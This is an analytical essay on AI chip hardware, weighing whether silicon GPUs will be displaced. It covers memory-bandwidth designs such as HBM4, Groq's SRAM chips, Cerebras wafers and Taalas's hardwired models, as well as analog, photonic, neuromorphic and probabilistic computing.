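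In 1990 Bell Labs demonstrated a simple digital processor that calculated with light. Beams of light normally pass through each other without interacting, so an optical switch needs a special material and a fair amount of power. Optical switches are also large because, as Asterisk explains, the channels that carry light can't be much narrower than its wavelength of hundreds of nanometres, while transistor features measure tens. If a switch is ten times as wide in both directions, only a hundredth as many fit on a chip. Light instead became the standard way to send data over long distances.

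All three rivals also had to compete with silicon that kept improving. When processors improved by 52% a year, a rival that started out ten times as fast lost its lead in five and a half years, which is less time than most new technologies need to become reliable. The efficiency of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic has lately improved by about 25% a year, and at that rate a tenfold lead would last ten years. I think this is the best historical argument for the Schumpeterian view, because the rivals failed while silicon was improving unusually fast, and it no longer improves that quickly.

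Parallel computing went through such a failure. Thinking Machines, an American company, launched a computer with up to 65,536 small processors in the mid-1980s, and in 1993 one of its later machines was the fastest in the world. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Few customers wanted to rewrite their programs for an unusual machine when ordinary processors would soon be much faster.

### The hardware lottery

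Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called a related problem "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay of that name. A research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran it far too slowly to show what it could do. In 2012, Google trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another group trained a network of the same size on three machines with GPUs.

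Once an idea succeeds, people keep improving it on the hardware that helped it succeed. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models since 2017, became popular partly because it can process every word of a training text at once, which keeps a GPU busy, while older designs had to read word by word. New hardware then has to run algorithms that researchers chose partly because they suit GPUs. If a new machine is ten times as fast as a GPU on the algorithms that suit it best, but no faster on transformers, nobody gains by switching to it for transformers.

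Software also makes it harder to switch to different hardware. Bergeaud and Rivaton, in *El silicio, y no el software, decidirá la carrera de la IA*, attribute NVIDIA's advantage partly to CUDA, the platform developers use to program its chips, which the company built up over decades along with libraries and expertise.

However, AI may be easier to move to new hardware than most computing. A few kinds of operation account for nearly all the computation, and a few companies buy most of the hardware. A developer that spends $10 billion on chips can afford to rewrite its software if the saving is large enough. Hooker's argument applies most strongly to machines that can't do large matrix multiplications well, because their makers would need new algorithms as well as new programs.

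### The rising cost of progress

Even the steady improvement of silicon chips has needed more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They measure research productivity by dividing the growth rate of transistor density by the effective number of researchers, which they estimate from companies' research spending. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, density grew by a constant 35% a year, while research productivity fell by about 7% a year between 1971 and 2014. At that rate, the industry must double its research effort every ten years to keep density growing at the same pace.

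Critics dispute what this means. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions why steady exponential growth should be the baseline. Roughly 25 doublings since the early 1970s have made chips about 32 million times as dense, so a doubling now adds far more transistors than the first one did. That is a fair point about the word "harder", but the exponential baseline is the relevant one for AI developers, who need compute to grow by a constant factor each year.

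*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms get more patents from each unit of research than they used to, and that the link between new patents and firms' productivity growth has held fairly steady. Asterisk concludes that companies have become worse at selling new ideas, citing farmers who don't buy better seeds. This may explain crop yields, but it explains chips much less well, because transistor density is a property of the product itself and customers have bought the densest chips eagerly.

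The rising cost has also driven manufacturers out. According to Infobae's *¿Se dirige la industria de los semiconductores hacia un colapso catastrófico?* (2026), about 25 companies could make the most advanced processors in the early 2000s, and four can now. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the best ones. More than 20 companies made advanced memory chips in 1990, and three now make nearly all of them.

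### Has AI restarted the cycle?

Bergeaud and Rivaton conclude that AI has restarted the innovation cycle in semiconductors. Technologies run into diminishing returns as they mature, but a larger market makes innovation more profitable. Cheaper chips once made new uses possible, which enlarged the market and paid for the next generation of chips. Now, in their view, better AI models make additional compute more valuable, and the revenue pays for more hardware.

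They borrow the idea of a restart from work that Bergeaud wrote with the economist Philippe Aghion and others. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, model an economy in which established firms improve existing products until, at a random moment, each runs out of ideas. New firms meanwhile invent products with fresh room for improvement. With a constant population, the model gives

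growth per person = improvement rate × share of products that can still improve

If products that can still improve do so by 4% a year and make up half of the economy, the economy grows by 2%. Growth can continue forever as long as new products keep arriving, even though each product eventually stops improving. The paper lists vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits as one such sequence of products.

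The model supports the Schumpeterian view less than it might seem to. It assumes that firms can always produce new inventions with enough research, and that each new product starts at a fixed fraction of the average quality of existing ones. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that growth in quality would stall without the second assumption. Growth in the model is also smooth because the economy contains many products, but the next invention for a single product, such as the AI chip, could come early or decades late.

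The column also differs from the model, in which only a new technology resets the clock. Demand for AI has so far paid for GPUs, high-bandwidth memory and better packaging, which are improvements to silicon. This is closer to what Bloom and colleagues describe, where the industry keeps up its pace by spending more.

The chip industry can certainly afford to put more into research. Infobae reports that chip sales grew faster in the first half of 2026 than at any time since the 1980s. TSMC's investment should reach about $62 billion this year, more than one and a half times the 2025 figure. That should be 36% of its revenue, down from 44% in 2023. Research effort in chips could therefore rise for several more years before cost becomes the obstacle.

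### Has growth already slowed?

The writer Magnus Vinding argues that growth in computing began to slow more than ten years ago. His main evidence is that the world's fastest supercomputer is at least ten times slower than it would be if the 1993–2013 trend had continued. Clock speeds, the price of disk storage and the number of computations per joule have also improved more slowly than before. He expects growth to decline gradually as physical limits approach, and thinks AI progress will slow too because it has depended on better hardware.

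The supercomputer figures support him. The fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking performed 6 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in 1993, 3.4 × 10¹⁶ in 2013 and 1.7 × 10¹⁸ in late 2024. The top speed grew by 94% a year before 2013 and 41% a year afterwards, so the 2024 machine was almost 40 times slower than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

But the ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI doesn't need. Leading AI supercomputers have grown much faster than those in the ranking, mostly by using more electricity, so Vinding is right that efficiency gains no longer account for most of the growth. But his conclusion about AI doesn't follow as long as companies are willing to buy more chips. He also notes that the growth of training compute has slowed since about 2018, but even fivefold growth a year means a 3,000-fold increase in five years.

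Forecasts that treated a single bottleneck as decisive have done badly. In about 2023, Asterisk considered a scenario in which memory bandwidth would limit training compute to a threefold increase by 2030, which it said "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. The name is weak evidence of the model's scale, but training Grok 4 that year used ten times as much compute as the largest run known in 2024. The scenario failed because developers can add bandwidth by adding chips.

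One participant in an online discussion of Moore's law made a more careful forecast in late 2021. They gave a 65% chance that ordinary AI chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance that they would perform a hundred times as many. The best widely available chip at the time was the A100, whose 400-watt version performs 0.78 trillion 16-bit operations per joule.

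| Compared with the A100 | Gain in operations per joule |
| --- | --- |
| B300 (2025), both at 16 bits | 2.6-fold |
| Rubin (2026), both at 8 bits | about 5-fold |
| B300 at 4 bits, A100 at 16 bits | 16-fold |

By the last measure, the tenfold gain has already happened. The forecaster would probably accept that measure, since he expected a factor of about two from better transistors and about five from low-precision arithmetic units. At a fixed 8 bits, if chips kept improving by 28–40% a year, they would reach roughly 9 to 11 times the A100's efficiency by the end of 2028, so 65% looks about right or slightly high. A hundredfold gain is very unlikely by either measure. Another participant objected that even tenfold was too optimistic, because transistor density alone wouldn't deliver it. He was right about density, but most of the gain came from changes in chip design and number formats.

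## Can digital chips be redesigned to move less data?

Yes, and several of the new designs are already in production. Chips that keep a model's parameters in on-chip memory can generate text for one user several times faster than a GPU. But on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon, so storing a model with a trillion parameters would take about 1,000 of the chips NVIDIA now makes for this purpose, compared with two of its GPUs. Nearly all the new designs extend the present hardware paradigm, and the established chipmakers have bought or teamed up with the main newcomers.

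### Faster HBM

The least disruptive change is to widen the existing path between memory and processor. HBM4, which arrived in 2026, has twice as many connections (pins) per stack as HBM3E. By Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM4's pins are slightly slower, so its higher bandwidth comes entirely from having more of them. Rubin's memory delivers 22 TB/s in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026).

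Since the first HBM in 2013, the bandwidth and maximum capacity of a stack have both grown 16-fold, or about 24% a year. Much of the extra capacity comes from stacking as many as 16 memory chips instead of four, because DRAM is getting denser more slowly than it used to. Ma and Patterson note that a fourfold increase in the capacity of one DRAM chip used to take three to six years, but the latest will take more than ten.

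Programs benefit from faster HBM without any changes, and the rated speeds are fairly accurate. The H200s in Olgun and colleagues' test reached 94% of their rated 4.8 TB/s. The drawbacks are the price and also the power use, since HBM4 saves little energy per bit.

### Memory on top of the processor

If the memory sat directly on the processor instead of beside it, vertical wires could connect the two across their whole area, and data would travel a shorter distance.

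Ma and Patterson describe two ways to combine memory and logic in one stack. The first puts arithmetic circuits into the bottom layer of an ordinary HBM stack. Bandwidth stays the same, but power falls by a factor of two to three because data travels a shorter distance. The second uses a custom connection with more wires, which also raises bandwidth. They estimate that placing memory and logic close together on separate chips gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt.

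Heat is the main obstacle to stacking memory and processor. An H100 can give off 700 watts, mostly from about eight square centimetres of silicon. With memory on top, that heat has to pass through the memory to reach the cooler. DRAM loses its charge faster when hot, and above about 85 °C ordinary DRAM needs refreshing twice as often. Putting the processor on top would help cool it, but its power would then have to come up through the memory.

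Ma and Patterson suggest running the arithmetic at a low clock speed and voltage, since generating text needs so little of it. A chip that reads 8-bit parameters at 20 TB/s for one user needs only 40 trillion operations a second, or 2% of an H100's peak. But a batch of 30 users would need 60% of that peak. A stacked chip that stays cool by computing slowly therefore can't run some of the large batches that make text cheap to generate, and it would be poor at training.

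Ma and Patterson give no measured temperatures, and their examples are mostly research proposals and an AMD concept. As of late 2026, no leading AI processor seems to have DRAM stacked on it.

They name four promising directions for research: stacking, processing near memory more generally, faster-responding networks and high-bandwidth flash. They don't rank the four but clearly prefer all of them to adding more arithmetic circuits. They also prefer processing near memory to processing inside it, at least in data centres. Arithmetic circuits inside a DRAM chip could get five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt, but the software would have to cut the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate.

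High-bandwidth flash is made by stacking the kind of memory used in solid-state drives. Ma and Patterson expect a stack to hold 512 GB, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack of the same bandwidth, and to use up to twice the power. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could hold parameters but not KV caches. Reading a whole stack would take about 0.3 seconds, so it best suits mixture-of-experts models, which need only a small part of their parameters for each token. SanDisk and SK Hynix are still developing high-bandwidth flash.

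### Keeping the model in SRAM

The American start-up Groq designed chips that keep parameters in SRAM beside the arithmetic circuits instead of fetching them from HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform* reports that the newest version, Groq 3, has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s. That is almost seven times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. In Groq's original design, the compiler (the software that translates a program for the chip) planned every step in advance, so the chip never had to wait for a number missing from its cache.

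A chip with more bandwidth needs fewer users to stay busy. Groq 3 can perform 1.23 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, which puts the corner of its roofline at about 8 FLOP per byte. With 8-bit parameters, four users are therefore enough to balance its arithmetic and memory, compared with about 300 on an H100. As long as the model fits in its memory, Groq's design largely removes the choice that providers using GPUs face between answering a few people quickly and serving many cheaply.

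The best available speed test comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, though NVIDIA published the result. *Avec Groq 3 LPX en pleine production, NVIDIA étend Vera Rubin* (Le Fil IA, 2026) reports that Groq 3 generated 3,400 tokens a second with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and contexts of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the best alternative. This is probably the speed for a single user, since 3,400 tokens a second would be very low for the total output of a rack of 256 chips.

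Even so, 3,400 tokens a second is far below what the memory allows. Each token took about 290 microseconds, while the rack could read all 31 billion parameters in less than two microseconds. Most of the 290 microseconds must have gone on something else, such as handling the long context, sending messages between chips and waiting for one layer to finish before starting the next.

NVIDIA also claims that a Groq rack paired with a Rubin rack gets 35 times as much output per megawatt as a Blackwell rack on models with a trillion parameters. Part of that gain comes from replacing Blackwell with Rubin rather than from Groq's design. The figure also applies to a premium service with a target price of $45 per million tokens. At that price, an agent generating 1,500 tokens a second would cost about $240 an hour.

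Groq 3 entered full production in August 2026. *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius expected to have it running later that year.

### Processors the size of a wafer

Manufacturers print many chips on a wafer of silicon and then cut them apart. The American company Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece, so data can cross it without going through cables or circuit boards. Every wafer has defects, so Cerebras builds in spare processing cores and routes data around broken ones.

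According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, a Cerebras wafer holds 44 GB of SRAM within fractions of a millimetre of its processing cores. That is enough for 88 billion 4-bit parameters, with no room left for context. Smaller transistors no longer add much memory, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Even Cerebras's previous wafer, made with an older process, held 40 GB.

Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone is not enough. They note that Cerebras and Groq chose SRAM alone before large language models existed, and both later had to add external DRAM. AMD and Cerebras (2026) announced a different remedy in July, in which AMD's GPUs process the prompts and Cerebras's wafers generate the text. The companies expected to offer it through Cerebras's cloud service in the second half of 2026.

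Barchart's *CBRS Stock Alert* (2026) reports that the two companies expect their combined system to produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as a system made only of Cerebras wafers. The estimate comes from the companies' own modelling of a trillion-parameter model, and it isn't evidence that the combination beats GPUs. If the modelling is right, using wafers for the whole job wastes most of the electricity.

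Cerebras sells its wafers, and its fast service has large customers. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI uses Cerebras hardware for some of its best models.

### Models fixed in the circuit

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, goes further and builds the parameters into the chip. Its first chip, HC1, can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The parameters are stored in memory whose contents the factory sets through the pattern of the wiring. According to AI Central, the company claims that a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that uses them. The chip also has some SRAM for the KV cache and small adjustments to the model.

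The table compares speeds on Llama 3.1 8B. The first, for the H200, is Taalas's speed divided by its claimed 73-fold advantage over that chip. The others come from AI Central and The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*.

| | Tokens a second for one user | Likely origin of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA H200 | about 230 | NVIDIA |
| Groq (earlier chip) | 600 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | 1,900–2,000 | Artificial Analysis |
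| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 | Taalas |

heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* pointed out when the chip came out that nobody had independently measured it. The speed is probably real, because Taalas put a chatbot online that anyone could try. But HC1 doesn't run quite the same model as the others. Bajic, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, acknowledges that Taalas compressed the parameters to 3 and 6 bits and that this made the answers worse. He is the company's co-founder and chief executive. The Kaitchup's author, who worked for Taalas as a contractor, says the effect on quality is clear.

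The 73-fold advantage also applies only to one user at a time. An H200 serving 73 people at 230 tokens a second each would match HC1's total output for one person. With a model this small, the H200 could come close to that total, at least with short contexts. The power saving may also be smaller than the factor of ten Taalas claims, since AI Central gives the card's power as about 200 watts and the H200 is rated at 700.

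Fixed parameters are a serious drawback when developers replace their models so often. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains that a new model changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and that Taalas says it can prepare a new design in about two months. If a company would use a fixed-weight chip for one year and a GPU for five, the chip must cost less than a fifth as much for the same output to be the cheaper choice. Bajic claims that Taalas's system costs a twentieth as much to build, which would leave plenty of margin if that holds for larger models.

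Redesigning digital chips to move less data is still unproven. Taalas offered its first chip, HC1, as a trial service and planned to deploy its second, HC2, in the winter of 2026. HC2 uses standard 4-bit numbers and is designed for models of about 20 billion parameters.

### A trillion parameters on a thousand chips

A model with a trillion 4-bit parameters takes up 500 GB. Each Groq 3 chip holds 0.5 GB, so the parameters alone fill 1,000 chips.

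| | Capacity of each | Number needed | On sale in late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Groq 3 chip | 0.5 GB | 1,000 | In production |
| Taalas HC2 chip | 20 billion parameters | 50 | Planned for winter |
| Cerebras wafer | 44 GB | 12 | Yes |
| Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 2 | Yes |
| Stack of high-bandwidth flash | 512 GB | 1 | No |

The Groq chips come in racks of 256, so the model needs four racks. After storing the parameters, those racks have 12 GB left, which is less than the 16.4 GB that one user with 100,000 tokens of context needed in the earlier 70-billion-parameter example. NVIDIA avoids this problem by leaving attention, and therefore the KV caches, to the Rubin GPUs. The model may need more than 1,000 chips, because Tom's Hardware reports that only the next Groq chip will support NVIDIA's own 4-bit format. If Groq 3 has to store the parameters in 8 bits, the model will need 2,000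 chips.

Each of the 50 Taalas chips would hold a different part of the model, so Taalas would need 50 designs, with two custom layers each.

Suppose the model uses all its parameters for every token and has 100 layers, with ten of the thousand Groq chips sharing each layer. A chip reads its 0.5 GB in 3.3 microseconds. The layers must run in order, so one token takes at least 0.33 milliseconds, and one user gets at most 3,000 tokens a second. Two Rubin GPUs would produce 88. The Groq system is 34 times as fast for one user but needs 500 times as many chips, and only ten of them are processing that user's token at any moment. To keep the rest busy, the provider needs about 200 users at once, or two for each layer. NVIDIA hasn't published a price for the racks, but a system this size makes sense only for a provider with many customers who will pay for speed.

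The network then affects the speed as much as the memory does. The ten chips in each layer have to combine their results about twice, so a token needs 200 exchanges. If each exchange takes one microsecond, the speed falls from 3,000 tokens a second to about 1,900. If each takes five microseconds, it falls to 750. Running attention on the GPUs adds at least one trip between racks for every layer.

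The amount of data is much less of a problem. If each layer passes on 16,384 one-byte numbers, and all ten chips receive them after both exchanges, each token creates about 33 megabytes of traffic. At full load, the system produces about 600,000 tokens a second, so it sends roughly 20 TB/s. The links in four racks can carry 2,560 TB/s.

Ten Groq chips have a combined bandwidth of 1,500 TB/s, slightly less than a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. In principle, that rack could serve one user just as fast by splitting every layer across all 72 GPUs, but GPUs fall well short of their bandwidth limit when the pieces are this small. Groq's advantage on very large models may therefore come more from short, predictable delays than from total bandwidth.

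SRAM chips could relieve the shortage of HBM only slightly. Tom's Hardware reports that Samsung has raised production of Groq's SRAM chips from about 9,000 wafers to 15,000. If each wafer yields 60 good chips, 15,000 wafers provide 450,000 GB of memory, as much as the HBM on about 1,600 Rubin GPUs. By comparison, Amazon's cloud business alone plans to install more than a million NVIDIA GPUs.

### Optical links

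An electrical signal fades as it travels along a copper cable, and fades over a shorter distance at higher data rates. At present speeds, copper works over a metre or two, roughly the height of a rack. An optical fibre can carry the same data for kilometres, but a device at each end has to convert between electricity and light.

Until recently, that device was usually a module plugged into the front of a network switch, some distance from the switch's main chip. Co-packaged optics puts the converter in the same package as the chip, which shortens the electrical part of the path. NVIDIA said in 2025 that this makes the network's optical links about 3.5 times as power-efficient. Its Rubin platform includes such a switch for links between racks, while the GPUs inside a rack still connect over copper. But when a laser or converter fails, a technician can replace a plug-in module more easily than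 a part inside the switch.

Optical links do little to reduce delays, because light in a fibre takes about five nanoseconds to travel a metre, roughly the same as a signal in copper. The travel time for 200 exchanges over 20 metres would add only 20 microseconds to each token. Most of the delay comes from the switches, the chips and the software. To reduce it, Ma and Patterson recommend switches that add up partial results on the way, networks in which messages pass through fewer switches, and chips that put small incoming messages straight into SRAM.

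### A new paradigm, or new products for old firms?

Faster HBM, stacked memory and optical links all belong to the present paradigm, because the processor is still a digital silicon chip that fetches numbers from a separate memory. Groq's chips and Cerebras's wafers belong to it too. They replace distant memory with much more SRAM, which processors have used as cache for decades, and their arithmetic circuits still have to read numbers from it.

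Taalas is a harder case because the parameters in its chips don't move at all, so most of the data has no separate memory. But the KV cache still sits in ordinary SRAM, and TSMC makes the chips on an existing process with the same transistors as other digital chips. Taalas has changed how the computer is organised but not its physical basis. Its chips also can't restart growth in training compute, because a chip with fixed parameters can't train a new model.

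The newcomers are mostly joining the established firms. NVIDIA agreed to a reported $20 billion deal with Groq in December 2025. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) describes the deal as a licence for Groq's technology, with Groq's founder and president moving to NVIDIA. Avcıoğlu calls it an asset purchase and the largest transaction in NVIDIA's history.

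AMD completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD plans to use Taalas's chips alongside its own GPUs. Cerebras is still independent and publicly traded, but it now relies on partners too. It has an agreement with AMD and signed another with Amazon's cloud business in March.

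So far this looks more like incumbents steadily improving than being replaced, but competition from Groq's design has changed what NVIDIA sells. In 2025 NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, an inference chip with cheaper memory, but Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA seems to have dropped it in favour of Groq 3. NVIDIA says that Groq's chips complement GPUs and won't replace them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a quarter of the data centre capacity for coding would use Groq chips. He therefore expects most of that capacity to use GPUs alone, even though coding agents are among the uses that gain most from fast text generation.

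## Could a different kind of hardware take over?

A different kind of hardware could take over, but probably not before about 2034 for running AI models, and later than that for training them. Researchers have built chips that calculate with analog memory cells, light, electrical spikes, random noise or superconductors. Most of the large efficiency claims for these chips cover only part of a machine or come from simulations. In one of the largest tests so far, analog chips ran most of the arithmetic of a language model with 8 billion parameters, and its score on mathematics problems fell by almost a third.

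### Analog in-memory computing

An analog in-memory chip stores each parameter as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and uses the same cell to multiply by it. The cells form a grid with a horizontal wire for each input and a vertical wire for each output. The chip puts a voltage V on each row. By Ohm's law, a cell with conductance G then passes a current of G × V into its column. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents in a column add up, so column j carries

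I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + …

The total current in a column is one entry of a matrix-vector product. For example, 0.2 and 0.1 volts across cells of 10 and 30 microsiemens give 2 + 3 = 5 microamps. All the columns work at once, so a grid of 512 rows and 256 columns does 131,072 multiplications in one step without moving any parameters. Conductance can't be negative, so designers represent negative parameters by subtracting one column from another.

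Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, describe a chip from IBM and Micron that fits far more parameters than earlier ones. They bonded a logic chip to flash memory and set each memory cell to one of 16 conductances. The chip performed up to 4.2 trillion operations per joule, and its errors were about as large as those caused by rounding the parameters to 3 bits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, an image classifier with 11 million parameters got 95.96% of answers right on the chip and 96.39% in ordinary software. The gap was wider with 100 categories, where the classifier got 76.57% right on the chip and 79.8% in software.

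The energy figure covers only the matrix products, because ordinary software did everything else, and it still isn't better than a GPU's peak. At its rated power, NVIDIA's B300 can do about 4 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, or 13 trillion at 4 bits. Some older analog chips were more efficient but held much less. *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* describes a speech recogniser with 45 million parameters spread over five IBM chips, the best of which reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule. At the flash chip's density, a trillion parameters would fit on about 250 chips the size of an H100.

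Analog arithmetic uses very little energy, but the rest of the computer is digital, so the chip has to convert each column's current into a number. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) estimates that adding numbers in analog form is about ten times as energy-efficient as adding them digitally, and finds that the converters use most of the energy in the array. Each extra bit of precision halves the gap between neighbouring signal levels. Halving the random noise to match takes about four times the capacitance and therefore four times the energy. An exact sum of 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit parameters can take 21 bits, so designers have to accept some rounding.

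The memory cells also add errors. A cell rarely settles at exactly the conductance the programmer wanted, and the conductance drifts afterwards. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) describes how to reduce this noise by adding up charge on precisely made metal capacitors. But such arrays can't hold all of a language model's parameters, so the chip has to keep fetching them from outside, much as a GPU does.

Until recently, nobody knew how well large language models would perform with these errors. The studies reviewed in *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) used language models of only 1–3 billion parameters. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3 8B, using a cluster of 16 analog flash chips for the matrix products in its layers and digital processors for the rest. The model's score on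 GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. The team provisionally estimates that the noise would have to be five times lower to keep the loss within 2%.

The main obstacle for analog chips is that reducing their noise takes more energy, and saving energy was the reason to use them.

### Photonic computing

A photonic chip can represent a number as the brightness of a beam of light. If a beam of brightness x passes through a component that lets through a fraction w of the light, it comes out with brightness w × x. A light sensor adds the brightnesses of the beams that reach it. The component is often an interferometer, which splits the beam between two paths, delays one of them and recombines them. The waves reinforce or cancel each other depending on the delay, so the fraction of light that leaves by one exit is cos²(φ/2), where φ is the delay as an angle. With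 no delay, all the light leaves by that exit, and at 90° half of it does.

The most advanced published experiment is probably Lightmatter's. The American company reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its photonic processor could run an image classifier and BERT, a small language model. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion per joule. That is about as efficient as an A100 and a little over half as efficient as an H100. Academic devices are much smaller. The processor in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) has nine inputs and three outputs, and can do 27 multiplications at once.

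Light uses almost no energy as it crosses the chip, but the equipment around it needs power. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) estimates that the heaters that set the delays in its design would use 7.8 watts, and the laser, converters and other electronics another 3.3. It estimates that each multiplication and addition would take 36.5 picojoules, and describes this as at least 220 times better than NVIDIA's GPUs. That comparison looks wrong, because an H100 needs about 1.4 picojoules for the same work at 16 bits, so the photonic design would use about 26 times as much energy.

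Start-ups promise much more efficient chips. According to Peddie's *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, the Tulkas T100 from Neurophos should perform 300–350 trillion operations per joule, and won't ship before 2028. Its 768 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may undo much of the saving, because reading an 8-bit parameter from present HBM takes about 55 picojoules, while the two operations that use it would take 0.006 picojoules on the T100. The chip would have to use each parameter about 9,000 times per fetch before the arithmetic used as much energy as the memory.

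The main obstacles for photonic chips are memory and conversion. Ben-Shlomi, who runs a photonic computing company, explains in *How photonic computing can move from promise to commercialization* that these chips can't store data as light, so they constantly switch between light and electricity. She also says that signals in large optical circuits become weak and noisy. The conversion also takes time. In the photonic design for image recognition in *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), optical processing and its converters account for most of the delay. Some of Ben-Shlomi's competitors have turned to optical links between ordinary chips instead.

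Using less electricity may not even be enough to make a chip better for the environment. *Green Light* (2026) estimates that making photonic chips for small devices emits more carbon per answer than running them does.

### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way brain cells communicate. Each artificial neuron keeps a running total. When a neuron connected to it fires a spike, the total rises or falls by the strength of the connection. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets. Because a spike is all or nothing, the chip adds connection strengths and never has to multiply. It also does no work for neurons that don't fire. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and 2% of them fire, the chip does 20 additions where a GPU would do 1,000 multiplications.

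This works well when little changes from moment to moment. Roy gives the example of a camera that reports only the pixels whose brightness changes, which could help a rescue drone steer on a small battery.

A transformer is close to the worst case for a neuromorphic chip. Nearly all the numbers in its layers are non-zero for every token, so few neurons would be inactive. If the chip represents an 8-bit number by counting spikes, each number can take up to 255 spikes, and 1,000 multiplications could become as many as 255,000 additions. Peddie concludes that no neuromorphic chip runs models like GPT or Llama efficiently today.

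The best result with a language model came from changing the model to avoid the problem. Perkowitz, in *The physics of novel computation*, cites a 2025 report that Intel's Loihi 2 chip had three times the throughput of a GPU for half the energy. But the model had only 370 million parameters, and its designers had removed the usual matrix multiplications. The comparison was with a small GPU for portable devices, running an ordinary transformer. The result was also preliminary, and it is weak evidence of how Loihi 2 would compare with a data centre GPU serving hundreds of people.

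Perkowitz and Peddie both discuss IBM's NorthPole alongside neuromorphic chips, and IBM has used 288 NorthPole chips to run language models. NorthPole is a digital chip that keeps model parameters in on-chip memory and doesn't use spikes, so its results support Groq's approach more than they support neuromorphic computing.

### Probabilistic and "thermodynamic" chips

Ordinary chips use energy to suppress random electrical noise, and some AI programs then use more to generate random numbers. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (Coles, Szczepanski and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the noise as a resource. The building blocks of the proposed hardware are circuits that fluctuate between two states or over a continuous range.

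The two-state version is usually called a p-bit. It flips at random, and its neighbours influence how often it is on:

probability of being on = 1 / (1 + e^(−input))

Each p-bit's input is a weighted sum of its neighbours' states. With an input of 0 the p-bit is on half the time, and with an input of 2 it is on 88% of the time. If all the p-bits keep updating, the network visits each pattern of states with a probability proportional to e^(−E), where E is a score, or "energy", that the weights determine. Training lowers the energy of patterns that resemble the training data, so the chip produces similar patterns just by running.

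The boldest claim comes from the American start-up Extropic. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, estimate that a chip of their design could generate images using about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of tiny pictures of clothes, reduced to black and white. Their model starts from random dots and cleans them up in several steps, and its energy use is

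steps × updates per step × number of p-bits × energy per update

One image takes 8 steps, and each step updates each of the 4,900 p-bits 250 times. At 2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per update, the total is about 20 billionths of a joule.

Jelinčič and colleagues generated those images by simulating the whole machine on GPUs, not by running such a chip. They measured the circuit that produces random bits and modelled the other circuits. They assumed, in the GPU's favour, that it ran at its full rated efficiency. But the energy advantage was much smaller on a harder task, generating colour pictures like those in CIFAR-10. Total energy fell only about tenfold, because the system also needed an ordinary neural network, a tenth of the usual size, running on ordinary hardware.

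Extropic has since finished designing a larger chip, Z1. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), Z1 has 269,568 p-bits and 215,904 adjustable connection strengths, uses less than one watt and should reach early customers in 2027. If the chip used one watt and every p-bit updated 50 million times a second, each update would take 74 femtojoules. The true figure could be much lower, but the published limits are too loose to confirm the 2 femtojoules in the model. The company also plans a cluster with a billion p-bits, which would need about 3,700 chips. The cluster would have roughly 800 million connection strengths in total, about a tenth of the number of parameters in Llama 3 8B.

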